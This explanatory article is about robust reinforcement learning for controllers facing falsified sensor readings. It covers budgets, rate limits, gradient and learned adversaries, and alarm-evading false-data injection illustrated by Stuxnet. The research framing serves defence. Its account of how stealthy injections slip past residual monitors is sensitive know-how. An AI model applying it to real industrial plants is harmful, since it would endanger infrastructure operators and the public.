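# Training a controller against an adversary that corrupts its measurements

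## Learned controllers and false measurements

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A simple example is a thermostat, which reads a temperature and switches a boiler on or off. Engineers traditionally write the rule linking measurements to commands from a physical model of the plant (the thing under control, such as a boiler, a robot or a wind farm). Reinforcement learning instead finds the rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator, where failures do little damage. Simulated sensors are normally exact, so a controller trained in simulation may not encounter the errors of real sensors until it is deployed. One remedy is to train it together with a second program, the adversary, which falsifies the readings within set limits to do as much harm as possible.

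### The control loop

A standard practice task is the inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a cart on a track. The state is four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart and of the pole. Many times a second, the controller reads the state and chooses an action, here a push on the cart to the left or right. The physics then determines the next state, and the controller receives a reward, a number that scores the step. It continues to receive reward while the pole stays upright, and the run, or episode, ends when the pole tips too far.

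The controller chooses actions according to a policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The policy uses probabilities because the controller has to try different actions to learn. Training searches for the policy with the highest discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value function V(s) is the average return from state s onward under a given policy.

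The states, the actions, the rewards, the discount factor and the probabilities p(s′|s,a) of moving from one state to the next together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A controller that sees the true state therefore doesn't need to remember anything, but false measurements remove this advantage.

Many controllers in this field learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps, then raises the probability of actions that did better than the value function predicted and lowers the probability of the others. It also clips its objective, so moving an action's probability more than a set fraction from its old value doesn't improve the objective further. This limits the damage from one unlucky batch.

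### How measurements go wrong

The mildest kind of error is random noise, which changes from reading to reading and averages out. Persistent bias does not average out. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, combine the two in a formula typical of how engineers simulate imperfect sensors:

x̂(t) = x(t) + η(t) + β

Here x(t) is the true value and x̂(t) is the reading. The noise η(t) is drawn anew at every step from a bell curve centred on zero, while the bias β is drawn once and stays fixed for the whole episode. Errors made this way are procedural noise, meaning that they are generated by a fixed rule and not chosen to achieve any goal.

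Sensors can have large unintentional biases. The Lion Air jet that crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, had a replacement angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. Keneally (2019), in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*, reported the investigators' finding that the sensor's installation the day before the crash had left it with an undetected bias of 21 degrees.

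Drift is an error that grows or shifts over time because the instrument itself is changing. CEOS's *Instrumental drift*, an entry in a glossary for satellite measurement, expressly excludes changes in the measured quantity from its definition. This distinction is difficult for a controller, which receives only the reading and cannot easily tell a slowly ageing sensor from a slowly warming boiler. The formula above contains no drift because β is constant within each episode, so a controller trained on it would not encounter gradually changing errors during training.

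Deliberate tampering can target a controller's weak points, which these errors hit only by chance. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. *Stuxnet 0.5*, written by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, analyzes an early version. The code waited for the plant to reach steady operation, which could take about 30 days. It then stored 21 snapshots of the plant's signals, taken one second apart, closed the valves on most of the centrifuges to build up gas pressure, and replayed the stored signals to hide this from technicians and monitoring systems. The attack was designed to raise the pressure to five times its normal level, but it is not known whether the pressure ever got that high.

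Langner (2013) points out in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the plant's own control program kept running on fake inputs throughout the attack. Its commands no longer reached the valves, so this part of the attack did not work by misleading a controller into doing harm, but another part may have. Natanz had a separate pressure controller for each group of centrifuges, which opened an exhaust valve whenever pressure passed a threshold. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers altered the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure would read as normal. If so, a sound controller kept the exhaust valve shut because its measurement was false.

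Attackers have continued to tamper with industrial plants since Natanz. In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), seven US agencies described attacks on the small industrial computers that run equipment at water, energy and government sites. The attackers disabled alarm and shutdown logic and falsified the data on operators' screens. Neither case shows an attack on a learned controller, because these false readings went to people and the control logic at Natanz was hand-written, but both show that attackers can reach a plant's signals.

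### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the formulation that most later work uses. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds one move to the ordinary control loop, in which an adversary perturbs the state observation before the controller receives it.

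1. The plant is in a true state s.
2. The adversary chooses a false observation ν(s) from a set B(s).
3. The controller acts on what it received, drawing its action a from π(·|ν(s)).
4. The plant moves on from the true s, with the usual probabilities p(s′|s,a), and the reward also depends on the true state.

Suppose the pole leans slightly to the right, and the adversary changes only the reading, so that it shows a slight lean to the left. The controller pushes the cart left, which is the correct response to the reading but makes the real lean worse.

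B(s) is the perturbation set, the list of all false observations that the adversary may present when the true state is s. Some such limit is necessary, because an adversary free to show anything at all could make the observations worthless and leave nothing to study. In their experiments with simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues first put all measurements on a common scale and then let the adversary shift each one by at most ε, the budget. A controller's worst-case value in state s is then the lowest value that any permitted ν can force on it:

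Ṽ(s) = min over ν of V(s), with actions drawn from π(·|ν(s))

For a fixed controller this minimum is well defined and, in principle, computable, whereas a single best controller for every state need not exist.

The partially observable Markov decision process was already a standard model for controllers that cannot see the true state. It fixes in advance the probability of each observation in each state, as for a sensor with known noise. Zhang and colleagues needed a different model because their adversary chooses observations based on the controller's policy and changes them if the policy changes.

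The formal analysis assumes that ν depends only on the current state and never changes, but a real attacker can break this assumption. Stuxnet's replay did, since its false signals were recorded earlier and had no connection with the current pressure. The signals would also have exceeded a small budget, because the gap between the recorded pressure and the real one grew for as long as the attack succeeded. The model fits a subtle attack, or a sensor that happens to be somewhat wrong in a harmful direction, better than it fits complete replacement of the signal.

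### Adversaries that push on the plant

Training against false measurements is easy to confuse with an older and better-known method, in which the adversary applies forces. Pinto and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, where the adversary could push the pole of an inverted pendulum or pull at the foot of a one-legged hopping robot. They reasoned that the mismatch between a simulator and the real world acts like an extra force (more friction than expected, for instance, acts like drag at the point of contact), so practice against well-chosen forces should prepare a controller for unfamiliar physics. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary learned to push the pole in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to speed up still more to stay underneath. Controllers trained this way handled changes in mass and friction better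 than ordinary ones, and on four of the five robots they also scored better with no adversary present.

These results may not carry over to false measurements, because both players in that game see the true state. If the adversary's policy is fixed, its pushes become part of the physics. The controller then faces an ordinary Markov decision process with somewhat less favorable transition probabilities, so the usual algorithms apply. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, point out that the controller is worse off when the adversary falsifies observations, even if the adversary's policy is fixed. Two different true states can then produce the same reading, so the controller faces a partially observable process, which is much harder to solve and usually requires memory of past readings.

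A shove moves the pole whatever the controller does, but a false reading does harm only through the controller's response to it, so a controller that ignored its sensors would be unaffected. In a three-state example from the 2020 paper, the policy that is optimal under true measurements gets no reward once the adversary intervenes, while a policy of acting at random still gets some because the adversary cannot affect it. Unlike training against forces, training against false measurements can therefore reward a controller for relying less on its sensors, which is likely to make it perform worse when the sensors are right.

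### From gradient attacks to whole plants

The first attempts to train controllers against false observations, from 2017 onward, borrowed the gradient attack from image recognition. This attack uses the controller's own neural network to find the small change of input that would disturb its output most, and applies that change without planning ahead. In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (2017), Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues changed the input in the direction that made the controller act more violently, and did so more often as training went on. They compared this with training on random perturbations of similar size. On the pendulum, the controller trained on gradient attacks performed far better under random disturbances, but the one trained on random disturbances did better when gradient attacks came more often than in training. For errors in mass and friction, they could not tell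 whether adversarial training brought a substantial benefit. These results all concern disturbances to the plant, as they left out their results on observation errors for lack of space. They compared only the best of 15 controllers of each type, because results varied so much between training runs.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried training controllers under gradient attacks on their observations, with poor results. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, an ordinary PPO controller scored about 3,168 with true measurements. That score fell to 174 when half of the training steps were attacked and to 6 when all of them were. The group's 2021 paper repeated this kind of training, and the Hopper controller still scored 2,755 with true measurements. Under the strongest attack, however, it scored 291, compared with 636 for a controller with no defence. The collapse in the 2020 test may therefore be partly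 due to details of the set-up. The failure to protect against attacks looks more consistent, though it did not occur on every robot. In the 2021 test, this training made performance under attack worse on two of the four robots and somewhat better on the other two.

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that gradient attacks are too weak to train against. They instead used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to lower the controller's total reward, and alternated between training the controller and the adversary. The figures below are for ordinary PPO controllers with no defence, and show how much the choice of error matters when its maximum size stays the same.

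| Simulated robot | Budget ε | True measurements | Random noise | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |

*Average reward over 50 episodes, from Zhang and colleagues (2021).*

Random noise barely affects the Ant. The learned adversary, with the same budget, makes it walk backwards, which is why the score is negative. The comparison slightly overstates the adversary's advantage, because the authors tried many settings for it and kept the most harmful, but that can hardly explain a gap of six thousand points.

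By 2026 researchers had extended the method from single robots to whole plants, including the simulated wind farm of Quick and colleagues. Quick and colleagues asked whether training against an adversary that aims to harm produces a more robust controller than training with random noise, a question the earlier papers leave open. The table does not settle it, because an attack that does more damage in a test does not necessarily train a better controller. The main comparison in the 2021 paper included no controller trained with random noise, and Mandlekar and colleagues trained one but reported no results for false observations.

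There is a decent case for training a controller on random noise and for training it against an adversary. Random draws will almost never produce the particular sequence of errors that makes a controller fail, so a controller can train on noise for a very long time without encountering it. But an adversary presents only the attacks it has found, and the controller may learn to handle little else, or may learn to discount its sensors so heavily that it makes poor use of good readings. Most sensor faults also aren't targeted at a controller's weaknesses. A fair comparison would have to give the noise and the adversary the same perturbation set, then test every controller on true measurements, random errors, and adversaries it never trained against.

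## Setting limits on what the adversary may falsify

Before training, an engineer has to fix the perturbation set by deciding which channels the adversary may alter, how large the error may be, how fast and how often it may change, and what the adversary may see. Many papers give only the size, as a single number ε. A plant simple enough to solve by hand shows how much this leaves unspecified.

### A plant with one sensor

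Let x be the water level in a tank, measured from the mark where it should stay. At each step the controller adds or removes an amount u, so x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). It corrects half of the deviation it measures, and the adversary adds an error e to the measurement, which gives u(t) = −0.5 × (x(t) + e(t)). Putting the two together:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.5e(t)

With true measurements, any deviation halves at every step.

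Suppose the measurement error is always b. The level settles where its next value equals its present one, so x = 0.5x − 0.5b, which gives x = −b. The controller then reads −b + b = 0 and makes no correction. The level gets 97% of the way to −b in five steps.

If the error now alternates between +b and −b, the level also alternates, between some +c and −c. If x = c when the error is +b, the next value must be −c, so −c = 0.5c − 0.5b and c = b/3. Each false reading partly undoes the effect of the one before.

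Finally, let the error be independent noise with standard deviation σ. The present level doesn't depend on the present error, so their variances add. Once the variance V of the level has settled, V = 0.25V + 0.25σ², which gives V = σ²/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.58σ.

If σ = b, all three errors have the same root-mean-square size, but they move the level by b, b/3 and typically 0.58b, so persistence matters as well as size. No error within ±b can do more damage than the constant one, because if x is within ±b now, the next value is at most 0.5b + 0.5b = b away from the mark. The previous section's procedural noise includes a bias that stays fixed for the whole episode, so on this plant random draws would come close to the worst case quite often, and a learned adversary would add little. A learned adversary is more useful where the harmful direction keeps changing, as with the pendulum.

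### Channels and sizes

*Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* describes attackers by what they know about the system, which signals they can read and which they can alter. Which channels the adversary may alter matters most when the controller can compare sensors. Suppose the tank has two level sensors and the controller uses their average. A constant error b on one sensor moves the level by only b/2. With three sensors and a controller that takes the middle reading, one false sensor has almost no effect as long as the other two agree. An adversary that may alter every channel removes this protection, and training against it does not reward the controller for comparing sensors. But sensors that share a network or a calibration procedure can go wrong together, so the adversary should be able to alter them together.

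The usual limit on the size of the errors lets the adversary change every measurement at once, each by up to ε. The states it can report form a box around the true state, called an ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ2 ball instead limits the square root of the summed squared errors to ε, so a larger error on one measurement leaves less for the others. The same ε therefore allows a much larger combined error under the ℓ∞ limit. Zhang and colleagues used an ℓ∞ limit of 0.075 on Humanoid, a simulated human figure with 376 measurements. A corner of that box has an ℓ2 distance of 0.075 × √376, or about 1.45, from the true state.

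Normalization can obscure the physical size of the adversary's budget, because ε usually applies to the rescaled signals. Suppose a boiler has a thermometer that covers 0 to 200 °C and a pressure gauge that covers 0 to 10 bar, and both ranges are mapped to the interval from −1 to 1. Then ε = 0.05 means 5 °C on one channel and 0.25 bar on the other, which might be a gross fault in a good thermometer and an ordinary error in a cheap gauge. If the engineer instead divides each signal by its standard deviation during training, and that was 2 °C for the temperature, the same reported ε means 0.1 °C, a fiftieth of the earlier budget. Zhang and colleagues' budgets run from 0.05 for a walking robot to 1.5 for a simulated arm, and neither figure on its own gives an error in metres or degrees.

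*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies ε in raw units, before any normalization inside the controller. This makes the physical error explicit, but using one ε for all coordinates still equates an error of one metre with an error of one radian. It seems better to give each channel its own limit εᵢ in physical units, taken from data sheets or calibration records, and convert afterwards. Quick and colleagues set their limits in metres per second, degrees and megawatts, and let each error change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step.

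### How fast the error may change

That last restriction is a rate limit. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, gave the general definition. Writing e(t) for the whole vector of added errors, a temporally coupled adversary has to satisfy two conditions:

‖e(t)‖ ≤ ε and ‖e(t+1) − e(t)‖ ≤ ε̄

The second condition, which limits the change in error from one step to the next to ε̄, was added for realism. With only a limit on size, a simulated wind could blow hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. The limit ε̄ was usually set to ε/5. Setting it above 2ε would have no effect, since two errors of size at most ε can never differ by more than 2ε.

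For the tank, with ε = b and ε̄ = b/5, the adversary can still build up the constant error b, its strongest attack, in five steps. The rate limit mainly weakens alternation, which was already a weak attack. When alternating, the error can now swing only between +b/10 and −b/10, which moves the level by b/30.

Something similar seems to happen on simulated robots. Liang and colleagues trained adversaries with different values of ε̄ against WocaR-PPO, a controller that an earlier method had made more robust to false observations. The attack worked well at ε̄ = 0.02 but weakened as they loosened the limit. It also weakened when ε̄ was close to zero, because the error could then hardly change. Controllers that they trained with their own method, against temporally coupled adversaries, remained robust across the range.

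This is odd because a looser limit permits every attack that a tighter one permits, so a perfect adversary could never do worse with more freedom. The result therefore reflects a failure of the search. With every sequence of errors available, reinforcement learning missed persistent attacks that it did find in a smaller space. Testing only against an adversary without a rate limit can thus make a controller look more robust than it is, even though that adversary has more attacks available. It would be sensible to test with and without the limit.

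In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) trained controllers against an adversary that altered the plant's dynamics, and limited how fast it could change them. The controllers also beat rival methods in tests without the limit. This result supports using rate limits in training, though it may not carry over to false measurements.

A rate limit can also grow with the attack. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) raise the limit, ε̄, at each step by α times the size of the previous error, with α between 0 and 1. Because this limit never shrinks, it stops restricting the adversary after about 2/α steps at full error, or 20 steps if α = 0.1. Their results on simulated vehicles are mixed. Against an undefended controller in a task called Ball-Run, the coupled attack raised the penalty for unsafe behavior to 242, compared with 49 for the most harmful uncoupled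 attack. In Car-Circle it reached only 2.7, compared with 26. The attacks also had different objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coupling.

Rate limits complicate the model because they make the permitted readings depend on the previous error as well as the true state. The adversary therefore needs that error as an input, and the simple formal model, in which the false observation depends only on the current state, no longer applies.

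### How often it may act, and what it may see

An adversary may have a budget for each step or for a whole episode. For the tank, a single false reading of size b moves the level by b/2, and the effect then halves at every step. If the adversary may falsify ten steps in a hundred, evenly spaced false readings never move the level much further than b/2, while ten consecutive ones move it by 99.9% of b. A limit of "10% of steps" therefore means little without a rule about consecutive false readings. A rule that forces them apart would exclude faults such as a stuck sensor, which produce long runs of false readings.

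What the adversary can see matters less for the tank than for the pendulum. It can add a constant error to the tank's measurements without any information, but it has to know which way the pole leans before it can show the opposite. Most training set-ups give the adversary the true state, though real attackers may know much less. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks*, the attacker learns from recordings of the task done safely and reads the current observation, but has no access to the controller's parameters and cannot query it. Sensor faults involve no attacker, so training against an adversary that sees the true state means preparing for very unlucky faults, which is reasonable if the other limits are realistic.

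### Limits that are too wide or too narrow

Suppose the tank overflows at x = R and runs dry at x = −R. If b is at least R, the adversary can show a reading of zero in both cases, and no controller can determine from that reading whether to add or remove water. Remembering past readings doesn't help, because with a constant error the reading z = x + b obeys z(t+1) = z(t) + u(t), exactly as a true reading would.

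Training against such an adversary rewards inaction. If nothing disturbs the tank and the level starts at the mark, the best policy is never to touch the valve, because false readings then do no harm. A slightly less extreme policy ignores any reading within ±b. This prevents the constant error from driving the level away from the mark, but it leaves real deviations of up to b uncorrected when the sensor is working and lets the adversary hide real deviations of up to 2b. Reacting more gently does not solve the problem. If the controller corrects a fraction k of the measured deviation instead of half, the constant error still drives the level to −b for any k between 0 and 2, and a small k slows recovery from real disturbances.

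*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this excessive caution in a small grid world with one rewarding goal and several penalized squares. When the adversary had wide freedom to alter the effects of moves, standard worst-case planning avoided the path to the goal.

Poor training results do not prove that the limits are too wide, though. Zhang and colleagues' Hopper controllers collapsed when trained under gradient attacks. Another method in the same paper used the same budget and still scored 3,523 with true measurements, so the task was clearly solvable at that budget.

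If the limits are too narrow, the controller learns almost nothing from the adversary. For example, if ordinary noise already moves the level by 0.58σ, an adversary limited to 0.1σ changes little. An easy check is to attack an undefended controller first. If several kinds of adversary barely lower its reward, the limits are probably too narrow to be worth training on. Liang and colleagues raised both ε and ε̄ from zero to their final values over the first half of training, so that it would not start too hard.

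### Scaling the attack so that the task stays solvable

A single attack budget can be too large in some places and too small in others. In an example from Schott and colleagues, a robot can lose nearly all its sensor information on open ground and recover, but the same loss on a narrow bridge makes crossing practically impossible. If there is another route, attacks near the bridge can be useful because the robot can learn to take that route instead. If there isn't, the attacks must be weak enough for the robot to cross.

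Their solution limits the damage instead of the error. Let Q be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. An attack is α-reward-preserving if

Q(under this attack) ≥ Q(worst attack) + α × [Q(no attack) − Q(worst attack)]

If the return is 100 on true measurements and 20 under the worst attack, then with α = 0.6 the adversary must leave a return of at least 68 achievable. This condition applies to the best policy against the attack, so the controller in training may do much worse. At α = 0 the condition allows every attack, and at α = 1 it allows only attacks that do not reduce the achievable return.

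Nobody can compute these optimal returns for a realistic robot, so the group approximates them. An existing gradient attack sets the direction of the error. A separate neural network, trained alongside the controller, estimates the return for each possible size of error, using a copy of the controller that lags slightly behind. The method finds the largest of 40 candidate sizes that meets the target, then draws the actual size at random so that it usually stays below that value. The formal guarantee doesn't hold under these approximations.

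The experiments used HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and started from a controller already trained on true measurements. Training continued for 30 million more steps under attack, with a nominal ℓ2 budget of 0.3 and occasional errors of up to 0.5. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. Controllers trained at one fixed attack strength did well near that strength and poorly at much smaller or larger ones. Drawing the strength uniformly at random gave broader protection, but the controller trained with α = 0.6 scored higher with true measurements and at every attack strength in the main comparison. Under two other types of attack, specialized controllers sometimes scored slightly higher than it did at particular strengths.

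This evidence is encouraging but rather thin. It comes from one robot and three training runs per setting, and the group chose the best settings using the same kind of tests that they report. The attacks were random or gradient-based, so it is unclear how well the method would work against a learned adversary that plans ahead.

### Limits from alarms and consistency checks

Many plants have monitors that compare each reading with a prediction and raise an alarm when the difference, called the residual, passes a threshold. If the plant will have such a monitor in operation, the adversary in training could face it too. For the tank, the natural prediction is the last reading plus the controller's action, and the residual turns out to be the change in the error:

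r(t+1) = z(t+1) − [z(t) + u(t)] = e(t+1) − e(t)

An alarm threshold on this residual is therefore a rate limit.

| Error in the reading | Movement of the level | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Constant b | b | b at the first step, then 0 |
| Alternating ±b | b/3 | 2b at every step |
| Noise, standard deviation σ | standard deviation 0.58σ | standard deviation 1.41σ |

The most harmful error is the hardest to detect. An adversary can even avoid the jump at the first step by raising the error gradually, and this alarm never limits the total error. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) similarly says that attacks that avoid alarms are often slow and long-lasting, and can seldom do severe damage quickly.

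How far an alarm limits the harm depends on the plant. Suppose the tank's level drifts back towards its mark, so that x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t). A constant error b then leaves a residual of 0.1b at every step, and a threshold τ limits the constant error to 10τ. But if the level tends to move further from its mark, with x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), an error that grows by 10% per step leaves no residual after it starts. The controller reads a level near zero while the real level keeps moving away. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) proves more generally that if a plant is stable only under control, an attacker with complete knowledge of the system can do serious harm without detection. Many of the robots and drones that people want to protect need active control to stay upright, so alarms may be a poor source of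 limits for them.

A monitor can also add up residuals over time. On the tank, their sum is the total error, so a threshold on the sum would act as a budget. But leaks and other real disturbances also add to the sum and cause false alarms. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, propose judging monitors by this trade-off, plotting the worst damage from undetected attacks against the average time between false alarms. An engineer could take the adversary's limits from such a plot, at the false-alarm rate the operators will tolerate.

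Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, replace the size limit with a limit on detectability. They restrict how much the attack may change the probabilities of the sequences that the controller observes. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when no statistical test can distinguish observations with the attack from those without it. In their small example, the plant starts in one of two states with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the controller has to choose the matching action. An adversary that always shows the wrong state cuts the expected reward from 1 to 0, but it also swaps the frequencies of the two readings. It can keep those frequencies unchanged by lying every time in the rarer state and half the time in the more common one. The expected reward is then 1/6, so making this attack completely undetectable weakens it fairly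 little.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also argue that hardening a controller can fail against large errors, and that it is better to detect these errors and switch to a contingency plan. This would justify leaving detectable errors out of training, provided the plant has a backup controller or a safe way to shut down. But the learned controller still runs the plant between the first false reading and the switch, so its training should include large errors that last at least that long.

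## Building the adversary

After choosing the perturbation set, the engineer needs a program that finds harmful errors within it. Gradient attacks take little compute but do not account for later steps. A learned adversary can optimize its errors over a whole episode, but training it may take millions of steps.

### Gradient attacks

To train a neural network, software calculates how the output changes with each weight. The same calculation gives the change in output for each input, so an attacker can use it to decide which way to push each measurement. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), originally to fool image classifiers:

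ŝ = s + ε × sign(∇J(s))

The loss J rises as the network's output gets further from the correct one, and the gradient ∇J(s) lists how J changes with each measurement. The formula uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so every measurement moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

Small errors can have a large effect when they all change the output in the same direction. Suppose a controller's output is a weighted sum of n measurements, each with weight w. FGSM errors of size ε change the output by nwε. Errors of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically change it by √n × wε. For the Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, n is 111, so FGSM errors have about 10.5 times the effect of random ones. Real networks are often close to linear over small changes in their inputs.

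An attack on an image classifier makes the correct label less likely, but a controller's situation has no correct label. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) used the controller's preferred action in place of the label and made that action less likely. The attack was tested on controllers for four Atari video games, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. In many cases an ε of 0.001, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, cut the score by half or more. The attack requires the controller's architecture and weights, but an attacker without them can train another controller on the same task and compute the errors from that. In the paper's tests, these errors still lowered scores in most games, though they did less damage the less the attacker knew.

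FGSM calculates the gradient once, at the true state, and that gradient may point the wrong way further out. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a stronger version that takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient each time and clips the total error to ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalizes this by moving the result back to the nearest point in the perturbation set after each step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set out the usual way to train on such attacks. An inner loop searches for the input with the highest loss, and an outer loop adjusts the network to lower that loss. Researchers have since used PGD to train voltage controllers for power grids, as a later section describes.

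Controllers may be easier to attack than classifiers. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) used 100 steps of PGD to try to force randomly chosen wrong outputs from an image classifier and from a Pong controller with a similar network. With ε set to 0.005 for both, the attack succeeded 15% of the time on the classifier and every time on the controller. They attribute this partly to training, because a classifier learns to widen the gap between the right answer and the others, while this type of controller learns only to estimate the return from each action.

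### Aiming for a bad action

Steering a controller away from its best action may produce only a slightly worse one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) instead aims for the worst action, using the critic. This is a network that estimates Q(s,a), here the return from taking action a in state s and then following the controller's usual policy. The attack looks for the permitted ŝ that minimizes

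Q(s, π(ŝ))

where π(ŝ) is the action that the controller takes on seeing ŝ. The first entry is the true state, because that is where the action will take effect. Zhang and colleagues noticed in 2020 that the original attack used the false state in both places, and so rated each action as if the false reading were true. Their corrected version did more damage.

This attack needs a good critic as well as the controller's network, and PPO does not provide one because its critic estimates only V(s), the value of a state. A common substitute is to show the controller the permitted reading with the lowest V(ŝ), but a reading that looks dangerous does not always cause a dangerous action. If the pole leans right and the attack shows it leaning further right, the controller pushes harder to the right, which may do little harm.

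Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed two attacks that do not use the critic from training. Robust Sarsa runs the frozen controller, learns a new estimate of Q from the results, and then attacks as before. The learning step penalizes large changes in Q for small changes in action, because an erratic critic gives useless gradients. The maximal-action-difference attack does not use rewards and needs only the controller's network. It searches for the reading that changes the action most, starting from a small random error because the gradient of the change in action is zero at the true state.

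The water tank from the previous section shows what an attack loses by ignoring rewards. Errors of +b and −b both change the valve command by 0.5b in size, so they are equally good for an action-difference attack. If the random start decides the sign anew at each step, the level typically moves by 0.58b. But if the reward penalizes distance from the mark, a critic-guided attack always picks the sign that pushes the level further from the mark. The error is then constant, which is the worst case, and the level moves by b.

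### What these attacks miss

The tank is an easy case because the most harmful error now is also the most harmful in the long run. Suppose instead that a robot comes to a junction. It gets a reward of 5 for taking a side exit, 10 for crossing a narrow bridge, and 0 for falling off the bridge. With true measurements, the robot takes the bridge and crosses safely. The adversary can make it choose wrongly at the junction, on the bridge, or at both.

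A critic-guided attack corrupts the reading at the junction to send the robot to the exit, because the critic values the exit at 5 and the bridge at 10. An action-difference attack also sends the robot to the exit, where the return is 5. A better adversary would show the true reading at the junction, wait until the robot was on the bridge, and then make it fall. The critic's estimates can't be used to find this plan because they assume that all readings from the next step on are true.

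Sun and colleagues used small examples of this kind to prove that four types of attack can miss the worst outcome: those that make the best action less likely, make the worst action more likely, minimize Q, or maximize the change in action. More gradient steps don't help, because these attacks optimize the wrong objective.

### A learned adversary

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the worst adversary for a frozen controller is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If the controller's weights never change, it responds to a given reading with the same probabilities every time, so the adversary can treat it as part of the plant. Controller and plant together then form a new Markov decision process:

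- The state is the true state s.
- The action is a false observation ŝ from B(s).
- The next state is s′ with probability p̂(s′|s,ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a), which adds up the ways that the controller's possible actions could lead there.
- The reward is the controller's reward with its sign reversed.

The lemma states that the best policy in this new process is the most harmful adversary for that controller. The proof penalizes observations outside B(s) so heavily that the best policy never uses them. Standard theory then guarantees, under mild conditions, that a most harmful adversary exists and can be deterministic.

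The controller's value under this adversary satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [r + γṼ(s′)]

A critic-guided attack minimizes almost the same expression, with the ordinary V(s′) in place of Ṽ(s′). In the bridge example, with no discounting, V is 10 on the bridge but Ṽ is 0. At the junction, an adversary using Ṽ compares 5 for the exit with 0 for the bridge, so it lets the robot go on.

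The lemma assumes that the controller's response depends only on the current reading. If the controller has memory, that memory becomes part of the state. When Zhang and colleagues attacked such controllers in 2021, they gave the adversary memory too.

A small plant can be solved exactly. In a grid world where the controller was a simple table with no neural network, their adversary could shift the reported position by one square, and made the controller hit a trap again and again. The weakness was therefore in the policy itself. For robots, they trained the adversary as a neural network with PPO:

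1. The adversary reads the true state s and draws an error Δ.
2. The program projects s + Δ into B(s). For an ℓ∞ limit, this means clipping each measurement's error to ±ε.
3. The controller acts on the result. The plant moves to s′ and returns a reward r.
4. The program stores s, Δ, −r and s′.
5. After a batch of steps, PPO updates the adversary and leaves the controller unchanged.

This procedure never uses the controller's weights or gradients, so it would also work on a hand-written controller. But it does need the true state, the reward and a very large number of trial runs, which a simulator supplies but a real attacker would rarely have.

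### The 2021 comparison

Zhang and colleagues also ran earlier gradient attacks on the undefended PPO controllers from the first section's table, with the same budgets.

| Simulated robot | True measurements | Critic-guided | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
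| Ant | 5,687 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

*Average reward over 50 episodes, from Zhang and colleagues (2021).*

Robust Sarsa, the best earlier attack, mostly made the Ant stop, whereas the learned adversary made it walk backwards. The learned adversary's advantage was much smaller on Hopper and Walker2d. It also had more attempts, since for each controller the group reported the most harmful of 100 to 200 learned adversaries but the most harmful of only 30 Robust Sarsa critics. The critic-guided attack did less damage than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

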